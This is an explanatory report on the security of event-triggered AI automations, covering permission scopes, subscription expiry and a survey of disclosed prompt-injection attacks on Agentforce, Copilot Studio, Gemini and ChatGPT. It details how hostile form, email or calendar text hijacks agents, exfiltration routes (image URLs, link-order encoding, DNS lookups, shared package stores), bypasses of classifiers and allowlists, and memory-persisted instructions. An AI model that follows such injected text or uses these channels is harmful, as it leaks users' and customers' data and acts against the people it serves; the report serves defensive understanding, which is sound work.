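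- **Document.** A trigger on changes or comments in one file admits everyone who can edit or comment on it. If a link gives anyone that access, the filter keeps out very few people.
- **Subject or keyword.** A filter for the word "invoice" reduces the number of runs but doesn't restrict who can cause them. An attacker who guesses the word can type it.

For the form automation, Netlify could filter by site and form, so a newsletter sign-up doesn't trigger a customer lookup. It can't usefully filter by sender, since visitors can type any email address.

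Alexander's arguments can also change what an event contains. The email example has one option to strip personal details from the payload and another to leave out the preview of the message's body. A task that only counts incoming emails doesn't need their text, so leaving it out removes an opening for attack without affecting the task. By default, the server in the example uses the less safe setting for both options, including the preview and leaving the personal details in.

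A smaller payload only delays the model's exposure to the visitor's words if the model then fetches the rest. If Netlify sent only a submission number and the employee's instruction was to summarize the message, the model would have to retrieve the message through the plugin. The model also has to read the message to judge a condition such as "only if the visitor sounds like a serious buyer", so it is exposed to the text even when the answer is no. A filter on Netlify's side keeps the text away from the model altogether.

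Filters don't limit how often a permitted event can occur either. The draft intentionally leaves out flow control, a way for the client to tell the server to slow down. The stated reason is that the model is the bottleneck, since it may need seconds or minutes for each event, while emails and chat messages arrive at a negligible rate by comparison. A script that submits a form a thousand times in an hour could still create a long queue of runs, each with access to the customer records. Slack limits how many events it sends to an app in a given period, which Sahni said protects both sides. For MCP, he suggested a standard notice that a server is holding events back, though he thought the first version might not need it. A platform can also cap the number of runs, and a website can make automated submissions harder.

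### Triggers in other products

Other companies' event triggers differ in how much the model decides after an event arrives. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, triggers run on Power Automate, the company's older product for linking business software. When an event occurs, Power Automate sends a payload to the agent, and the agent's model chooses which tools to use. This resembles the form automation in ChatGPT, and a stranger's message reaches the model at the same point.

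Google's Workspace Studio works more like a traditional workflow. The user picks a starter, such as a new email, and lays out the steps that follow. The Gemini model can summarize or sort text within a step, but when the steps are fixed, it doesn't choose the next one. A hostile email could still cause a false summary, but it could less easily trigger a search or a message that the user had not put in the flow.

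Anthropic's routines are saved tasks for Claude Code that can start on a schedule, through a request from another program, or in response to activity on GitHub. To connect its contact form, a company would have its website send the request. GitHub events can also carry text from strangers, since anyone with an account may be able to propose a change to a public project and write its description.

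Smithery, a company that connects AI agents to MCP servers, has its own version of the subscription pattern. When a customer switches on a trigger, Smithery asks the server to subscribe and keeps renewing the subscription. The server sends each signed event straight to the customer's address. This keeps the contents of the events from Smithery but also prevents it from scanning them for prompt injection, so the server or the customer has to do any scanning.

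## Whose authority an automation uses, and for how long

In the form automation, the employee is allowed to read the customer records and post in the team's chat. The visitor is not allowed to do either, but his message starts the run and supplies the name and address that the assistant searches for. Such a program is called a confused deputy. It holds one party's authority, and another party induces it to use that authority on their behalf.

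The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer shared by many customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Customers could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system accepted the request and the output replaced the billing data.

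The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly, but the compiler was acting on behalf of both its owner and the customer, and had no way to indicate whose permission it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a resource that includes the permission to use it. If customers had been required to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, this customer could not have passed one for the billing records.

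### The visitor's influence over the employee's permissions

The drive in the form automation is in the same position as the operating system. It receives a search with the employee's valid token and returns the matching records.

Suppose a visitor enters the email address of a real customer instead of his own. The assistant looks up that customer, as the employee instructed, and posts a summary. A stranger has now chosen which customer record the assistant opens, even though the message contains no hostile instruction and the model has made no mistake. The harm is small while the summary goes only to colleagues. If the employee later adds a step that emails each visitor a reply based on their account history, the same trick could send a customer's history to somebody else.

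Prompt injection gives the visitor more influence than Hardy's customer had. The customer could only fill in a file name, but a message that the model follows can also affect which tools it calls and what inputs it gives them.

Under Alexander's design sketch for MCP Events, receiving an event does not authorize the assistant to act, and any tool call that follows must go through the normal authorization. This prevents an event from adding permissions, but it doesn't prevent the misuse of permissions the assistant already has. For example, the employee is allowed to search the drive, so a search triggered by an event would pass normal authorization.

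The employee's permissions at least limit what the automation can do. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, calls to an app inherit the permissions of the service behind it, whether they come from ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's programming interface. Administrators can also disable an app or restrict it to certain roles. A visitor who took full control of the run still couldn't open a file that the employee can't, but most employees can open far more files than this task requires.

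### What the task needs and what the scopes grant

The table compares what the form automation needs with the permissions that each kind of service commonly offers. The drive and mail examples are Google's scopes, and the chat example is Slack's. A particular plugin may request narrower or broader permissions. The form automation doesn't use mail, but a similar one could start from an email instead of a form.

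| Connected app | What the task needs | What a common permission grants | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netlify | Reading new submissions to one form | Tools that also deploy sites and manage access controls and environment variables | Changing the public website, reaching stored secrets |
| Drive | Reading the customer records | Reading every file the user can open | Contracts, salary lists, files that colleagues have shared |
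| Team chat | Posting in one channel | Posting as the user wherever she can post | Other channels and direct messages |
| Mail, if used | Reading the message that started the run | Reading the whole mailbox | Years of correspondence, password reset links |

Some services offer narrower permissions. Google has a Drive scope that covers only files an app created or that the user opened with it, and a mail scope that reveals headers but not message text. A Slack bot with its own identity can normally post only in channels it has joined. These options would remove much of the unneeded access, though they aren't always practical. The narrow Drive scope works well if all customer records are in one spreadsheet that the employee can select once, but badly if the sales team creates a new document for every customer.

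Broad scopes make more sense for ordinary programs. A backup program needs to read every file, but its code only copies them to one place, so it does less than its scope allows. In an assistant, a model makes many of the decisions that code would make, and it chooses its next step partly based on text it has just read. The scope therefore has to provide protection that code provides in an ordinary program.

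Scopes also rarely limit the recipient or the number of records. A "read files" scope allows a single lookup for one inquiry, but it also allows ten thousand lookups in a night.

More detailed scopes would have a drawback too, because somebody has to approve them. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports on work at NIST, the US standards agency, to apply least privilege to AI agents. Least privilege means that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. NIST is also looking at just-in-time credentials, which a program obtains shortly before it needs them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the agency's identity program, warned that such policies must avoid "consent exhaustion", where people face so many requests that they stop reading them. An employee who had to approve 40 narrow permissions would probably understand them less well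 than four broad ones.

### How permissions add up

Each connected app has its own token, and Netlify's server doesn't receive the token for the drive. But the assistant can use both tokens during the same run and copy what it reads from one app into a request to another.

The number of possible routes for moving data grows faster than the number of apps. An assistant that can read from *r* apps and write to *w* apps has up to *r* × *w* routes. With ten apps that allow both, there are 90 routes from one app to a different one, but the user has seen only ten consent screens. The screens could not have listed these routes, because each service has information only about its own data.

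For example, reading the drive seems safe to the employee because it changes nothing, and posting in the team's chat seems safe because she posts there all day. Together, the two permissions let the automation copy any file she can read into any channel where she can write. Connecting a contact form lets strangers influence what the automation does. She would have to consider all three connections together to notice the risk, but she probably set them up months apart for different reasons.

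Disconnecting apps that no task uses is an easy way to reduce this risk, because it removes their tokens from every future run, including unattended ones.

### The maker, the reader or a service account

When someone types a request to an assistant, it makes sense to use that person's permissions. But nobody requests a run that an event triggers. For example, a visitor without an account might trigger a run whose result goes to a sales team that didn't ask for it. The platform can use the credentials of the person who built the automation, those of the person it serves, or an account that belongs to the automation itself.

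**The maker's credentials** are the simplest choice because the maker is already signed in. In 2025, for example, event triggers in Microsoft's Copilot Studio authenticated with the account of the person who had built the agent. But other people can benefit from the maker's access. In the form automation, a contractor in the team's chat who has no right to open the customer records could still read summaries of them. The drive's access controls would not prevent this, even if they worked correctly on every search.

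This arrangement also ties a company process to one person's job. If the employee leaves and the company closes her accounts, the inquiries stop reaching the sales team. If she moves to another department and keeps her accounts, the automation continues to act in her name, possibly with permissions from her new job that have nothing to do with sales.

**Using the credentials of the person served** avoids the contractor problem. OpenAI does this for sites that users build in ChatGPT and share within a workspace. IT之家 reports that colleagues sign in to the same site with their own permissions and use their own connected data, so two people can open the same page and see different records. This suits a page that someone opens, but a post in a team's chat has many readers, and the assistant writes it before anyone reads it. The platform would need to check what each member of the channel may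 see and include only what all of them may see.

**A service account** would suit the form automation best. The company could give it access to the customer folder and one chat channel, and that access would stay the same when the employee switched jobs. But ChatGPT's plugins don't support service accounts, according to Zuplo's compatibility page. The company could approximate this by creating an ordinary user account for the automation and connecting the apps through it, if each service's license terms allow it. That account would need an owner, or it could easily be forgotten.

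A service account limits what a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't prevent someone from misdirecting the deputy. The visitor could still influence which customer record the assistant opens, but the assistant could not open the salary lists.

### Why events can outlast a token

The form automation also depends on an access token, which lets ChatGPT call a server's tools, and a subscription, which lets the server send events to ChatGPT. These two kinds of permission end in different ways.

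| | Access token | Event subscription in the April 2026 sketch |
|---|---|---|
| What the server checks it against | The user and the token's scopes | The user's right to receive this event with these arguments |
| When the server checks | On every request | At the start, then "periodically" |
| Lifetime | Often about an hour, usually renewable | Set by the server, 30 minutes in one example, renewable |
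| What ends it | Expiry or revocation | A missed renewal, cancellation, or a check that finds the user has lost access |

The most important difference between requests and events is whether the server checks an access token. OpenAI's *Authenticate your users*, a guide for plugin developers, instructs them to have the plugin's server verify the token each time ChatGPT makes a request. When the server sends an event, it relies on its own record of the subscription and receives no token from ChatGPT. Events can therefore continue after the token has expired or the employee has lost access to the data.

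In the April version of Alexander's sketch, a server with logins identifies each subscription by the user, the callback address and a long random identifier. ChatGPT can't change the event or its arguments under an existing subscription. If it tried to switch a subscription from the contact form to the job application form, the server would treat the change as a new request and check the user's permission.

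On servers without a login, anyone who knows the callback address and the random identifier can renew, change or cancel the subscription, so the identifier works much like a password. The sketch requires the identifier to have at least 122 bits of randomness, which makes guessing it impractical, and advises clients to keep it out of web addresses and routine logs.

The April sketch made expiry mandatory, so a subscription ends unless the client renews it. Smithery's version for its own platform works the same way, as do some older event systems. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for a server that connects assistants to Outlook mail, describes subscriptions that have a stored expiration time and that the server must keep renewing with Microsoft.

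MCP may not include the rule in this form. The proposal by pja-ant grew from 4 sets of changes in April to 25 in June, and a later draft reportedly allowed subscriptions that never expire. *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (Shapiro, 2026) still described the formal proposal, SEP-3415, as a draft on October 30, about four weeks before the project's index showed it as final. A company that relies on expiry should check which version its servers implement.

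Subscription expiry, even where it is mandatory, doesn't end forgotten automations, because the client's software renews subscriptions automatically for as long as the automation exists. In Alexander's example, the server would stop sending events within half an hour if ChatGPT crashed and never came back, but the renewals would continue for years if the employee forgot about her automation. Ending forgotten automations requires a separate deadline that a person has to extend.

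### After someone loses access

Suppose the employee's automation watches a confidential chat channel, and her manager removes her from the channel at ten in the morning. The sketch recommends, but does not require, that the server "periodically" check permissions again, and it gives no interval. A server that checks only at midnight would send her assistant another 14 hours of confidential messages.

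The strongest reason to keep expiry mandatory is that it can shorten this gap, provided the server checks permission again at each renewal. Events can then continue after the loss of access for at most the subscription's lifetime or the time between periodic checks, whichever is shorter. With a lifetime of 30 minutes, the limit is half an hour even if the server never makes a periodic check. Without expiry, the limit is the time between periodic checks, and there is no limit if the server doesn't make them.

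Microsoft has a firmer rule for events in Fabric, its data analytics platform. Fabric checks that a user has permission to subscribe when they create an event listener, and it keeps checking for as long as the listener exists. If the listener's owner loses the permission, Fabric pauses delivery. This is easier for Microsoft because it controls both the events and the permissions. An MCP server often relays events from another company's service and may not detect a permission change there until it checks.

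Sending less data also helps. The sketch advises servers to include only enough in an event to identify it and let the client fetch the rest with a tool. That fetch needs a valid token. A former channel member would receive message numbers, but the server should refuse her assistant's request for the messages.

When a server does notice that a user has lost access, it should end the subscription and tell the client. In the sketch, it does this with a termination notice on an open stream, an error in the reply to a poll, or a signed error message to the callback address, depending on the delivery mode. ChatGPT doesn't support streaming or polling for events, so only the signed error message is available. If that message doesn't arrive, or ChatGPT doesn't act on it, the employee sees only that her automation hasn't run, which is also what she would see on a day without messages.

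When a user disconnects an app in ChatGPT, ChatGPT should cancel any subscription on a server with logins before deleting the user's token. It has to identify the user to cancel the subscription, and it normally needs a valid token to do so. If it deletes the token first, the server may keep sending events until the subscription expires. ChatGPT can discard those events, but the server will still have sent them.

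A relay adds another set of permissions. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* says a typical MCP deployment may involve several clients, servers and authorization servers (the systems that issue tokens), as well as the services behind them. Unique's server subscribes to a user's new Outlook messages as soon as the user connects the account, before anyone creates an automation. If ChatGPT then stopped using that server, the server could remain connected to Outlook, and the user would have to disconnect it separately.

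*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for emergencies such as a stolen account. An identity provider or security tool could send it to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This would stop tool calls that depend on those tokens. Because subscriptions aren't tokens, events would continue until the next renewal or permission check unless servers also end subscriptions after receiving notice of the revocation.

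Losing one permission also leaves the others working. If the employee loses access to the drive, the form still triggers runs and the assistant still posts strangers' messages to the chat. If she loses access to Netlify, a run that has already started can still search the drive. To stop the automation reliably, she or an administrator has to delete both the task in ChatGPT and the connections. The sketch has no request for listing a server's active subscriptions, so anyone looking for forgotten ones would need to check the platform's own record.

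### Lessons from IFTTT

Researchers studied similar problems on trigger-action services years before chatbots had automations. The best known of these services, IFTTT ("If This Then That"), lets a user connect accounts and set up rules, first called recipes and later applets, such as "if someone tags me in a photo, save it to my drive". IFTTT holds tokens for the connected accounts and acts when the user is away, much as ChatGPT does in the form automation.

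Surbatovich et al. (2017) analyzed 19,323 unique recipes in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, labelling each trigger and action by who could see the data and who could cause the event. A recipe had a secrecy violation if it moved data to a place where more people could see it, and an integrity violation if it let a less trusted party cause a more trusted action. About half of the recipes had at least one violation. The form automation has both kinds, since a stranger causes a search of private records and the result goes to a wider group.

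That figure measures potential risk. The researchers had the recipes but did not observe attacks on the people using them, and some violations are what the user wants, as when someone sets up a rule to publish photos for other people to see. When the researchers manually examined a random sample of the risky recipes, they found possible harms ranging from embarrassment to the spread of malware.

In *If This Then What?*, Bastys, Balliu and Sabelfeld (2018) considered a different attacker, someone who writes an applet and publishes it for others to install. They showed that this person could hide code in the applet that put private data in the web address of an image. When another service fetched the image, the data reached the attacker's server, while the applet otherwise worked normally. They classified 30 percent of a collection of 279,828 applets as able to violate privacy in this way.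 This figure again counts opportunities for an attack. The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is a task template from a dishonest plugin developer.

In a 2017 preprint, Fernandes, Rahmati, Jung and colleagues tested the permissions that IFTTT held and found that 75 percent of its channels, the connections to outside services, used tokens with more privileges than they needed. An attacker who broke into IFTTT could use those tokens against many people at once.

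*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2018) proposed tokens that work for only one rule. The service that performs the action also requires proof that the trigger occurred. An attacker who stole the token for "if the smoke alarm sounds, turn off the oven" could not use it to turn the oven on, or to turn it off when the alarm had not sounded. In tests, these protections added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule and reduced the number of rules the system could process by 2.5 percent. The slowdown is therefore too small to justify broad tokens, although every participating service would have to change its software.

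The findings on excess permissions and risky combinations of services carry over well to assistants, but the percentages don't, because they describe IFTTT's users and rules at the time. The analysis also becomes harder with a language model. An IFTTT rule names its trigger and action in advance, so a researcher can usually tell from the rule where data may go. If a rule copies contact form submissions to a chat, a hostile submission can put offensive text in the chat, but it can't make the rule search the drive.

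The tools and tokens available to a run of the form automation determine what it can do, whereas the employee's instruction only describes what she wants. A rule-specific token is harder to define when the model chooses the steps, but it is possible for a narrow task like this one, which needs one kind of search and one destination. Later proposals for task-scoped tokens build on the same idea. Proof that the trigger occurred would add little protection, because the visitor really did submit the form and the proof would be valid even if his message was an attack.

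## How hostile text in an event turns into actions and leaks

The employee's tokens limit what the form automation can reach, and a hostile visitor can use that access only if the model follows the instructions in his message. Because he is outside the company, he also needs the stolen data sent somewhere he can read it. Researchers have demonstrated complete attacks of this kind on several commercial assistants, and three of the attacks started from a form.

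### From a message to a leak

An attack by indirect prompt injection usually has five steps:

1. The attacker writes text in a place the assistant will read, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a web form.
2. The platform adds the text to the model's input, next to the user's instruction.
3. The model treats part of the text as an instruction.
4. The model makes a tool call that the user didn't want, and the platform executes it.
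5. Private data reaches a place the attacker can read, which is called exfiltration, or a record changes.

The model's mistake is in step three. Everything else looks like the assistant's normal work, so ordinary security software has little to notice.

In the form automation, the visitor would submit what looks like an inquiry but includes directions for the assistant. Netlify would deliver it with a valid signature, and the platform would start a run. If the model followed the directions, it might search the drive for all customers instead of one. The drive would then return a full customer list, and the last step of the model's task is to post to the team's chat.

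The attack can still fail at this point, because the visitor can't read the team's chat and needs another way to get the data out. If the Netlify plugin's publishing tool is available during the run, the model could put the list on the company's public website. The model could also add a link to its chat post that points to the visitor's server and has customer data in the web address. Many chat services fetch linked pages to show previews, and that request would send the data to the visitor before anyone clicked. If the employee later extends the automation to answer inquiries by email, the visitor can have the records sent to him.

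Some attacks work without sending any data out. A visitor could get the assistant to tell the sales team that a well-known customer has changed its bank details. The team would see this in a post from their own automation, which they have learned to trust, rather than in a message from a stranger.

### What a trigger changes for the attacker

When an assistant only answers questions, an attacker who emails a user has to wait until she asks about her inbox. The assistant may also search thousands of messages and read only those that seem relevant, so the attacker has to write an email that the search will find. An event trigger removes both obstacles, because the attacker's message starts the run and the model reads it every time.

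The attacker also chooses when to send the message. If he sends it at three on a Saturday morning, nobody in the sales team will look at the chat until Monday. He can retry as often as he likes, and no user is there to question why the assistant has started reading contracts.

Triggered runs are also easier to defend in some ways. A new run normally has no earlier conversation, so there is no long private chat to steal. The task is the same each time, and the platform's operator knows before the run begins that it will include a stranger's text. The operator could therefore give the model far fewer tools than in a chat, where the user might ask for anything.

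The visitor to the contact form also doesn't know which apps the employee has connected or what her instruction says, and the form sends him no reply that could tell him. How much this protects the company depends on which channels the assistant can use to send data out, because a hijacked assistant can reveal its own setup as easily as it can reveal customer data.

### Attacks through web forms

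ForcedLeak was the earliest of the three form attacks. Noma Security found it in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and it affected organizations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, which turns public form submissions into sales leads.

The attacker typed instructions into the form's description field, which normally holds a customer's comments. Nothing happened until an employee asked the agent to process the new lead. The agent read the instructions along with the comment, used its own access to the customer database to collect data about other leads, and put the data into the web address of an image. When the software loaded the image, it sent the data to the attacker.

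Salesforce had a list of domains from which its software would load such content. One domain had expired, so an outsider could register it and receive data at an address Salesforce still trusted. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) describes the attack, which Noma scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, as a proof of concept.

Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8 Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun to stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. This blocked one route for leaking data, but a model could still follow a stranger's instructions and try to send the data another way.

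Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the next attack to be disclosed, PipeLeak, in which text in a public Agentforce lead form caused the agent to return customer data by email. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't help against this, because the agent never has to load anything from the web. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce said it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

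The same disclosure covered ShareLeak, a flaw that Capsule Security found in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It is the closest match to the form automation. The attacker filled in a comment box on a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's product for sharing files and lists. Copilot Studio combined the comment with the agent's instructions, and the agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker.

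STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520 — Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reports Microsoft's assessment that an attacker needed no account and no action by a user, and that Microsoft knew of no real attacks. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 7.5, with a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, meaning no unauthorized changes to data. The score therefore doesn't reflect the email that the hijacked agent sent in the company's name.

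Claw Times dates Capsule's report to November 24, 2025, and Microsoft's patch to January 15, 2026. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the official vulnerability record followed a week later. Claw Times also claims that the patch did not fully fix the vulnerability, but Capsule or Microsoft would need to confirm this.

### An agent that any email could start

In February 2025, the security company Zenity reported to Microsoft that triggers exposed Copilot Studio agents to prompt injection. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes the attack in detail and is the best public account of how an outsider can explore an automation before stealing data from it.

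Zenity worked on a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built and Microsoft had shown in a promotional video. The agent started whenever anyone emailed a certain inbox. It then looked up the customer and forwarded the request to the right employee.

The attack took several emails. The researchers first got the agent to reply with the names of its tools and knowledge files. They then asked for one of the files by name, and a few seconds later the agent emailed them the contents. Finally, they had the agent use its Salesforce tool to fetch customer records. It sent dozens, as many as fit in one email. No one at the simulated company had clicked on anything or asked the agent a question.

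No real customer lost data, since the file in the replica had about ten rows and Zenity had filled the database itself. But the agent had the same kind of access as the original, and each step relied on a permission that a customer service agent plausibly needs. The permission to answer emails helped the attackers most, because it let them extract data and see the result of each attempt, which a visitor using a contact form could not do.

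Microsoft rated the flaw critical, issued a fix on April 24, 2025, and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognize hostile text and keep it from the agent. Zenity's attack emails stopped working, but the company warned that other wordings would get through. Seven months after the fix, Capsule reported ShareLeak, a flaw in the same product that used the same kind of route to send data out. A classifier can make attacks harder, but it doesn't make it safe to give an agent customer records, strangers' messages and a tool for sending email.

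Zenity advised listing the addresses allowed to trigger an agent, which suits an inbox that colleagues use but not a public contact form.

### Attacks that wait for the user

In four other well-known attacks, the hostile text arrived without the user's help but did nothing until the user asked the assistant for something. An event trigger can take the place of that request.

In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Google's Gemini by putting instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini read these titles when the user asked about upcoming events. The researchers used the permissions Gemini already had to delete calendar entries and start a video call. In an apartment with connected devices, they raised the shutters and switched on the boiler. Some attacks delayed the action until the user's next message, so that it seemed to be a response to that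 message. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added classifiers, confirmation prompts and stricter handling of links.

These were demonstrations, like the other attacks in this group, but they show that prompt injection can do more than steal data. If a tool can change something, an attacker can cause harm through it without ever receiving an answer.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that uses a company's email and documents to answer questions. The attacker sent the user an ordinary-looking email. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included data from those documents. The user's software then loaded the image. Microsoft fixed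 the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

ShadowLeak targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that works through many sources by itself, after a user had given it access to Gmail. A hostile email told the agent to search messages from the personnel department for employees' names and addresses, and the agent then sent them out by opening a link. Dataconomy notes that the attack took place entirely on OpenAI's cloud infrastructure rather than the user's computer, out of reach of the victim company's defenses. OpenAI patched the flaw after the security company Radware reported it in June 2025.

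OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. *ZombieAgent* describes Radware's next attack, which got around this rule. The attacker supplied a set of ready-made links, and ChatGPT opened some of them unchanged. The links contained no private data, but the attacker could see on their server which ones ChatGPT had opened and in what order, and that sequence spelled out the data.

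ZombieAgent used the permissions of connected apps, including Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. The attack required the user to ask ChatGPT to do something with her email, or to share a hostile file with it. Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware did not say how OpenAI fixed it. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that ChatGPT may no longer open links from emails unless the links appear in a well-known public index.

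### Attacks through the platform's own machinery

The remaining cases are less like the form automation because they begin when the user opens a prompt or link. They are still relevant because data leaked through channels that neither the user nor a plugin's developer could have blocked.

ChatGPT can write and run small programs in a container, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still look up website names in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. An attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain sees the lookups for names in that domain, so a program can send data out by putting it in the names it looks up.

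The attack began when a user pasted in a malicious prompt from the internet, perhaps one that promised better answers, or opened a malicious GPT. In the demonstration, a GPT presented as a doctor read a patient's test results and sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said no. It operated on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so the false answer was probably a mistake rather than concealment. OpenAI had found the underlying problem itself and completed a fix on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use.

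Check Point later found a route between two ChatGPT accounts, described in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Containers from different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all fetch software from the same internal package store, which let any container attach notes to a package. A container in one account could therefore leave a note that a container in another account could read.

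The attacker left instructions in a shared store and gave the victim a prompt or a shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look for them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question as usual, but also read her email through the connected Gmail account and left the results in the store for the attacker's account to collect. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* that the attacker needed no server of his own.

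Check Point Research's *AI Research* listing dates the report to September 8, 2026. OpenAI has shut down the package store. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, wrote that nobody had reported real-world abuse at the time of publication. That is only moderately reassuring, because the traffic stayed on OpenAI's own domains, where a victim would have had trouble finding it.

An attacker can also target the tool that builds automations. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported in July that a single phishing link could have let someone misuse the builder to create malicious agents. The attack needed the victim to click the link, whereas the visitor in the form automation redirects an agent that the employee made herself.

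At AppSec Day Israel (2026) on October 6, researchers presented another attack that used a shared package manager, and used ChatGPT's task scheduler to get links past its web restrictions. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, summarized a flaw that let a shared ChatGPT link steal the data of any signed-in user who opened it. The security company Parameter Labs found the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it and paid $5,000. It was a conventional weakness in web code, so the model did not need to follow any hostile text.

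None of these disclosures involves MCP Events, which ChatGPT had supported for only a month when Willison wrote. The ShareLeak and Zenity attacks are the closest evidence of what could happen with MCP Events, because in both, a stranger's text could trigger an agent.

### Which attacks needed the user's help

Security companies use "zero-click" loosely. Zenity uses it for an attack that required no action from anyone at the victim's company, while Radware uses it for one that starts when the user asks ChatGPT about her email. The table lists these two kinds of attack separately.

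| Case | Where the hostile text was | What the user had to do | How data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | Nothing | Email |
| Zenity's Copilot Studio agent | Email | Nothing | Email |
| ForcedLeak | Public web form | Ask the agent to process the lead | Image |
| Gemini invitations | Calendar invitation | Ask about the calendar | Several ways; some attacks only caused actions |
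| EchoLeak | Email | Ask a related question | Image |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Ask Deep Research to work through the inbox | Link opened on OpenAI's servers |
| ZombieAgent | Email or file | Ask for help with email, or share the file | Links opened on OpenAI's servers |
| DNS channel | Prompt or GPT | Paste the prompt or open the GPT | Directory lookups |
| Cross-account channel | Prompt or shared conversation | Use the prompt or continue the conversation | Shared package store |

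The need for the user to ask about their email is hardly a safeguard, since people connect their email in order to ask about it. But it delays an attack and often means someone is looking at the screen when the assistant acts. The two cases that needed nothing from the user both involved agents set up to handle incoming messages, like the form automation.

### Four kinds of exit

Data leaks most often through links and images in these cases. A web address can contain data, and any machine that requests the address sends that data to the address's owner. The company's network can at least record the request if it comes from the user's browser, but not if it comes from the platform's server.

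Platforms can allow only certain domains, but they have to keep the list current. ForcedLeak used an expired domain that was still on the list. Forbidding the assistant to change links is a weaker defense, because its choice of which link to open can still reveal information to an outsider who observes it. ZombieAgent worked this way. If the assistant can open any of *n* links, each opening reveals up to log₂ *n* bits, or 5 bits for 32 links. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so seven openings would be enough to leak it, while a long contract would take many thousands. A cap on the number of links opened in a run therefore protects documents much better than phone numbers or passwords.

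**Writes to a connected app** can leak data when the attacker can read what the assistant writes, as on a public website, in a document shared by link or in an open code repository. The attacker can also use a write to set up a later leak. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity used crafted records to make Salesforce's Einstein assistant redirect customer contacts to domains under an attacker's control. The company's own staff would later send data to addresses they believed were their customers', so no data had to leave during the run.

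**Messages to other people** leak the most data with the least effort. Zenity's agent put dozens of records into one technically ordinary email. Only a rule limiting who may receive the assistant's messages would have stopped it. The form automation is safer in this respect because its one planned message goes to a fixed group of colleagues. It loses that protection if the chat tool can also post in channels that include suppliers or customers, or if the chat service fetches link previews.

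**Shared infrastructure** includes the directory lookups and the package store in Check Point's cases. Users can't see these channels, and approval prompts don't cover them, because the platform doesn't classify the traffic as an outgoing message. Only the platform can close them. Both of Check Point's channels required a tool for running code, which an automation that looks up a customer and writes three sentences doesn't need.

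OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode restricts several ways data can leave ChatGPT. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes how Check Point found a way to bypass it using pop-up windows. OpenAI fixed the gap on September 18, 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

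Blocking the routes by which data can leave works well against the attack a researcher has just reported, and it protects data even when the model is fooled. But other routes can remain open after a fix. Salesforce blocked images and then had to deal with email, and OpenAI blocked changes to links and then had to deal with fixed links. A vendor that relies on this method has to find every route, including features its engineers don't think of as routes for data. The method also does nothing about attacks meant to change a record or mislead a colleague.

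### How an attack survives the run

A hijacked run normally ends when the task ends. To stay in control, the attacker has to leave text somewhere that the assistant will read again.

Hostile instructions can persist in ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user and brings them into later conversations. In Radware's demonstration, the user shared a hostile file once, and ChatGPT saved two instructions from it. One made ChatGPT read a particular email from the attacker and follow the orders in it every time the user sent a message. The other made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attack continued in new chats, and the attacker could change the orders by sending a new email.

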